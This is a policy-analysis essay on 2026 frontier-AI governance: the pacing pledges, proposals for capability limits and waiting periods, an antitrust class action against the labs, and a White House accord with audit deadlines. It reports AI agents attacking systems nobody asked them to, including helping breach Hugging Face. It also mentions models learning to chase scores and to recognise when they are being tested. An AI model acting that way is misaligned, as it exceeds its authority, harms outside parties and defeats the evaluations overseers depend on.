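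Separating the two documents makes sense for a company with duties in several places, but it gives companies a reason to put their boldest promises in the voluntary document and only cautious ones in the legal one. The small fine weakens that reason. Even for the smallest company the law covers, $1 million is at most 0.2% of annual revenue, so a company that badly wanted to release a model could break a legally binding promise and pay the fine.

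Companies can change some of the law's terms only by persuading the legislature to amend them. For example, a developer must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it, and must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

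## The 2026 pledges to pace and audit frontier AI

California's law makes a large developer follow its own safety framework but doesn't limit how fast it may build stronger models. In September 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies said publicly that AI development had to slow down. Later that month six companies promised the White House they would have their safety controls audited. Both agreements started from a general principle, and the companies were still working out the terms in early December.

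### What the executives endorsed

The phrase "pacing the frontier" came from the companies' staff. In July, 1,171 employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. They wrote that competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, both signed, but by December they disagreed publicly about one of those tools.

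On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive proposed a plan based on the phrase. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." His first reason was that AI had begun to speed up the building of the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement, which might advance faster than people's ability to control it. His second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. About 700 of the agents helped break into Hugging Face, a platform for open models, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026).

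By pacing, Amodei did not mean that companies should stop training models. They should take enough time to make each one safe, and outside evaluators should confirm that they had. His plan had three steps:

1. Each company gives independent evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked" progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
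3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first step. It promised to let outsiders see how it worked, without naming a speed.

Three rivals soon backed the essay, as Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development* reported. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed on the need to pace the frontier and promised evaluators with the same access. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the essay pointed "towards the right path forward" but the details still needed work. He linked it to his company's call for an industry standards body. Elon Musk, who heads SpaceX and its AI unit, wrote, "Dario is right."

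Musk then added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. In practice this is a different principle, because Amodei's first worry was about what models do inside the companies before release. A company that followed Musk's version could withhold every new model from the public and still use it to design the next one at full speed.

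| Executive | Endorsed | Left open |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Slower gains in capability; evaluators inside Anthropic | How much slower, and who measures it |
| Altman | Pacing in general; evaluators inside OpenAI | Most of the other two steps |
| Hassabis | The direction of the essay; a standards body | The details |
| Musk | Amodei's argument | Any policy of his own; whether research slows |

Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* concluded that neither Altman nor Musk had endorsed the full plan. Musk expressed agreement but came closer to dissent than the other two supporters.

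One objection from outside the companies was that the wrong people were setting the pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepted that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous but asked whether the industry should police itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. A company in the lead has an obvious interest in a slowdown that preserves everyone's position. That is a good reason to let somebody else choose the terms, even if Amodei is sincere.

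### Amodei's terms

On 30 November Amodei proposed that the terms should be law. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, again rejected a pause, as "both infeasible and undesirable", and set out five principles for legislation. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describes them:

- Developers would assess a frontier model's risks when they start training it and when they start using it internally, as well as before they release it. They would also disclose serious incidents.
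- The government, or outsiders it approves, would test models and audit companies. A regulator could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk.
- Independent evaluators would have access close to an employee's.
- A company would wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation, and the regulator could extend the wait.
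- A model that reached a given level of capability would have to meet matching safety standards, or the regulator could stop its training or deployment.

Several of these terms would constrain Anthropic. The terms also give a regulator the final say, which Anthropic's own safety policy never did. Some politicians thought the terms too weak. Representative Greg Casar, quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), wants to ban AI too powerful for people to control. He rejects the principle of pacing, but he isn't a later dissenter, because he never endorsed it.

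Amodei also announced steps that Anthropic was taking without a law requiring them. The company had postponed the start of its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. It would use the delay of at least six weeks to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its makers intend. If the improvements were not good enough by January, the company would wait longer. It had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, and was moving more than 100 others.

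Anthropic would also try a shorter version of the proposed wait. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make the next generation more capable.

If a company finished a stronger model every 90 days, a 90-day wait would mean it was always building with the previous model. With a 14-day wait, it could build with the newest one for 76 of every 90 days. The difference gives a rough idea of how much more restraint Anthropic will accept if its rivals have to accept it too. Even so, Anthropic has now delayed a training run on its own, although it gave up its promise to pause alone in February.

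Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* doubts that the delay means much, because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the run begin. Anthropic had already told investors, in a share prospectus filed on 26 October, that it was delaying a new model "for more than a month". The writer accepts that the company probably did move something, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Investors may therefore have a stronger claim to the truth about the delay than anybody who relied on the pledge.

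METR, the nonprofit that tests AI models, reviewed internal data and found that Anthropic was developing AI around twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The September essay appeared while METR was still working on its review, so the finding can't show whether the pledge changed anything. A second review in 2027 could show this by using the first as a baseline.

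The only term that both Amodei and Altman accepted in September, employee-like access for evaluators, has already become weaker. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that the companies have let evaluators in but withheld full employee-like access to protect trade secrets. Nobody withdrew or publicly dissented. The companies seem to have settled for less once they learned what full access would involve.

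### OpenAI's limit

OpenAI wants to limit how capable models become, while Amodei wants to control how quickly companies use them to build more models. On 22 November Pachocki proposed common limits "based on perplexity and other measurements", which developers would not cross until they could understand and monitor AI well enough. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) notes that the proposal did not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it.

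Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made this a company position on 30 November. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people" and says that a developer should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reproduces a post in which Altman called the proposal a "high-level idea" and said the details "will matter a lot".

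Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A tester gives the model a passage one token at a time (a token is a word or part of one) and records the probability that the model gave to each token that came next. If those probabilities are *p*<sub>1</sub> to *p*<sub>N</sub>, the perplexity is:

(*p*<sub>1</sub> × *p*<sub>2</sub> × … × *p*<sub>N</sub>)<sup>−1/N</sup>

Suppose the model gave three tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, whose cube root is 1/4, so the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A lower perplexity means better prediction.

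OpenAI publishes the logarithm of perplexity, also called the loss. According to Exame, the loss on a fixed sample of the company's own code was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. Pachocki thinks new abilities may appear between 0.68 and 0.70, though he doesn't know which ones. He did not propose that range as the limit, so the industry has a suggested measure but no threshold.

On 4 December Kaplan published Anthropic's own figures and explained why he thought the ruler was a poor one. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* summarises the reply. His main objection is that perplexity covers only pretraining. Companies then use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks, and this can make a model far more capable without changing its loss. Kaplan compared OpenAI's losses with an index of overall capability that Anthropic uses:

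| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A rule against going below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Kaplan also warned that developers could game the measure, and that a limit on pretraining alone would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which can teach models to chase scores. In Anthropic's recent tests, models with more pretraining had scored somewhat better on alignment, although he said the models were also getting better at recognising when they were being tested.

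The table is a convincing argument against a limit based on perplexity alone. But OpenAI had asked for perplexity "alongside other evaluations", so the two companies disagree less than the exchange suggests. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz made similar criticisms and added that the scores depend on how text is split into tokens, but still found the measure useful.

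Any single numerical threshold can go out of date. Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic used fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026. California's law uses that figure to help identify frontier developers.

### Principle, reading or cost

Most of this dispute is about how to read the principle. Both companies have said which terms they would accept, and the two lists overlap enough for a compromise. Kaplan would combine tests of finished models, tests of whether they can evade monitoring, tracking of how much AI speeds up research, embedded auditors, and a waiting period before a company uses a frontier model to build its successor. OpenAI has also committed to embedded evaluators, and wants the first threshold to depend on whether people can monitor the model.

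The companies may disagree about the principle in the longer run. Amodei wants to slow down so that safety work can keep up, which implies that companies could speed up again once it has caught up. OpenAI argues that humans might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond their understanding. On that view, solving alignment would not by itself justify going further. This difference hardly matters while safety work is behind, but it would become important if one company announced that alignment was solved.

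How much a limit would hurt each company is harder to judge because nobody has proposed a number for it. A ceiling on pretraining would most hurt the company with the best pretraining, and a wait would most hurt the company that is fastest at turning one model into the next. OpenAI's proposal doesn't look designed to spare OpenAI, since Mowshowitz reads its chart as showing a huge improvement in pretraining from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 and a further gap to its next internal model. Musk's position would hurt a company least, because a company that continues research at full speed and only delays some releases loses some sales without falling behind its competitors.

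OpenAI has also begun to use one pledge to support the other. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI's side points out that the companies promised the White House they would establish standards, and suggests discussing perplexity as part of that work. Anthropic signed that promise too, so it can hardly refuse to discuss a common measure, but the promise does not oblige it to accept perplexity.

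### The antitrust suit

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four consumers filed a class action, *Buist v. Anthropic PBC*, against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). They claim that the companies illegally agreed to improve their products more slowly. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids competitors to agree on unreasonable restraints of trade. The plaintiffs want a jury trial, an injunction and triple damages.

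The complaint relies on public statements, not leaked emails. It describes an agreement that the companies "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". In its account, Amodei's essay was the offer and the other executives' support was the acceptance. Two days after the essay, Altman said that OpenAI didn't intend to wait for an antitrust exemption. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

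Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. The plaintiffs say no such waiver exists and cite his remark as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating. They don't allege that the safety concerns are fake.

The companies' best reply is probably that they never agreed to restrict competition. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the US Supreme Court required plaintiffs to allege facts that plausibly suggest an actual agreement, not just similar conduct by rivals. "Dario is right" is an opinion, and Altman's promise to admit evaluators doesn't limit any product. The complaint's strongest fact is Lehane's account of weeks of private work between competitors, which could have produced something more definite than their posts.

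The plaintiffs must also show that they were harmed, but new products kept coming out. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the essay and two more models in November. The plaintiffs can argue that the models would otherwise have been better or cheaper, but they would need evidence of what the companies held back.

Appealing to safety may help the companies less than they expect. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous. A standard aimed at a particular hazard, such as a test of whether a model can escape its container, would be easier to defend than a general agreement to improve models more slowly. Companies can also usually join together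 to ask Congress for a law, even one that would reduce competition, so Amodei's November proposals carry less legal risk than a private pact with the same terms.

The claims were still only allegations on 26 October, when Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) mentioned lawsuits over the alleged coordination. A week later, *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026) advised the companies on how to avoid further suits.

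### Why a firmer pledge can be riskier

A pledge is more useful when each member can count on the others to keep it, but antitrust enforcers look for that kind of understanding between competitors.

| What a company says | How firmly it is bound | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| "The industry should slow down" | Hardly at all | Low |
| "We will wait 14 days, whatever others do" | Until it openly changes its mind | Low |
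| "We will wait 60 days if our rivals do" | Only while all of them wait | High |
| "We and our rivals will all wait 60 days, and anyone who doesn't will pay" | Firmly | Highest |
| Nothing, because a law requires the wait | Firmly | Very low |

The conditional promise in the third row is especially unattractive because it obliges a company to do little yet reads like an offer to restrain trade. Companies can avoid this problem by making separate promises or by asking for a law, and Anthropic did both in November. But separate promises leave the careful company at a disadvantage, and Congress may not pass a law.

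The suit could also weaken the September statements as commitments, whoever wins. The companies have good reason to argue in their defence that the statements were opinions and bound nobody. A company that later objects to the terms of pacing could quote that defence against its critics. If a judge instead treats the statements as an agreement, executives will be slower to endorse the next principle in public.

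### The White House accord

Seventeen days after the essay, Amodei and Musk joined Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and OpenAI's Brockman in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Jeff Bezos of Amazon and Lisa Su of the chip maker AMD attended the meeting but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

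The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the single page. Each company promises four layers of control:

- Internal controls monitor what its models can do and how they behave, during training and after release, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats. They must also keep models from hacking into systems.
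- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
- An independent committee of the board oversees all this and receives the reports.

None of the four layers requires a company to slow down. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." A company could speed up and still keep every promise in the accord, as long as its controls worked.

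The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards, and said it might make sense to turn the steps into law over time. No court can enforce the accord, but President Trump called it "almost like a constitution" and "morally binding". The comparison with a constitution is poor, since a constitution specifies who decides disputes. As a moral commitment, though, the accord is firmer than the September posts. Its text says that the companies "are committed to doing this", whether or not anyone requires it, so a signatory can't plausibly claim that it was only describing its opinions.

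Crowell & Moring point out that the meetings on standards may raise antitrust concerns of their own. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, is a vice chair of the task force that oversees the accord. His involvement may reassure the companies that the commission won't sue them, but private plaintiffs still can.

### The December dates

On 3 December the task force and the six companies agreed on the first dates, which Stan lists:

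| What each company promised | Due by the end of |
|---|---|
| A staff team that watches whether its models are safe | December 2026 |
| An outside auditor under contract | December 2026 |
| A public plan, with dates, for technical controls | December 2026 |
| Minimum internal standards for those controls, in force | January 2027 |
| A meeting of independent directors on whether it is complying (a target only) | January 2027 |

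The wording is weakest at the end. In the White House statement quoted by CNA (2026), the companies "committed" to the standards but only "will aim" to have the board committee meet. The promises remain voluntary and set no deadline for an auditor to finish its work.

A company can also hire its auditor before the standards are set, so in December neither of them may know what the auditor will check the controls against in February. Demanding standards may give the auditor more to inspect than the company expected, while weak ones may require even an honest auditor to report that inadequate controls pass.

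"Minimum internal standards" could mean one minimum for all six companies or six that the companies write for themselves. The word "internal" suggests the second, while the accord's promise to meet and establish standards suggests that a common one might follow. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor and specifies no single method of testing. The five December promises also leave open:

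- whether an auditor may test unreleased models, or only read the company's own results;
- whether the public, the government or the other signatories will see its findings;
- what happens to a training run or a release if the auditor finds that a control has failed;
- who decides when a company and its auditor disagree.

The board committee must make sure that the company fixes any problems, so it comes closest to being the decision-maker. But its members owe duties to the company, which may lose money by waiting.

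### If a signatory refuses

Suppose that in February 2027 an auditor asks to test a model that one of the six companies is still training. The company refuses and offers its own test reports instead. Around the same time, the other five agree that no company should start a large training run until its containment has passed an outside test, and the same company rejects that standard.

If endorsement creates a duty, the company's objection to the auditor is harder to justify than its objection to the standard. The company promised "independent assessments", and an auditor who can only read the company's reports isn't making one. It may refuse a particular test, perhaps to protect secrets, but it must then give the auditor another way to detect a failure. It also promised to help establish standards, but not to accept whatever the other five chose. It has to explain its objection to the containment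 test and propose a standard of its own that would constrain the company.

The rhetorical view predicts that the company will keep praising audits but object to this one on security grounds. The company should give way if somebody with an audience quotes its earlier words, but not if the disagreement stays private. The sceptical view predicts that publicity will matter much less than what the company has to give up. On this view, the company will accept tests that require no sacrifice and refuse the first one that threatens an important model, regardless of what it said in September.

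If only an agreed procedure can bind a dissenter, the company will get its way, because the six have given nobody the power to overrule it. The six would end up with different audits and different minimums. The result should change if they first adopt a procedure, such as a two-thirds vote or arbitration, and the company then loses under it.

| View | Event that would support it | Event that would count against it |
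|---|---|---|
| Endorsement creates a duty | The company reports its own refusal and offers a check that would really constrain it | It hides the refusal and offers nothing |
| Endorsement constrains through argument and reputation | It gives way soon after the refusal becomes public | It refuses openly for months and loses nothing |
| Endorsement only postpones departure | It complies until an audit would delay a valuable model, then leaves or stops cooperating | It accepts a costly delay that no law requires |
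| Endorsement binds only with an agreed decider | It accepts a ruling that it opposed, after refusing the same thing without one | It ignores the ruling, or gives way without one |

In the first row, the evidence shows only whether the company acts as though it has a duty.

The December deadlines won't show which of the four views is right. Hiring an auditor is cheap compared with training a frontier model, so all six companies could do it for any of the reasons above. The January standards will be more informative if the companies publish them, because readers could check whether each standard would have stopped anything the company did in 2026.

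Microsoft and Amazon attended the September meeting but did not sign, so their conduct can be compared with that of the signatories. If they hire similar auditors and give them similar powers, state laws, customers or investors are probably influencing the companies more than the accord is. If only the signatories do so, the accord may have changed their conduct, or it may have attracted companies that already planned to hire auditors. Budgets and contracts from before 29 September could help show whether the signatories already had such plans.

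The most useful test would be an audit that finds a serious fault shortly before an important release. An outsider would want to know whether the company delayed the release, who made it do so, and whether it acted before or after the finding leaked. Since the companies haven't promised to publish what their auditors find, the public may never hear of such a case unless the auditor's contract allows the auditor to disclose the finding.
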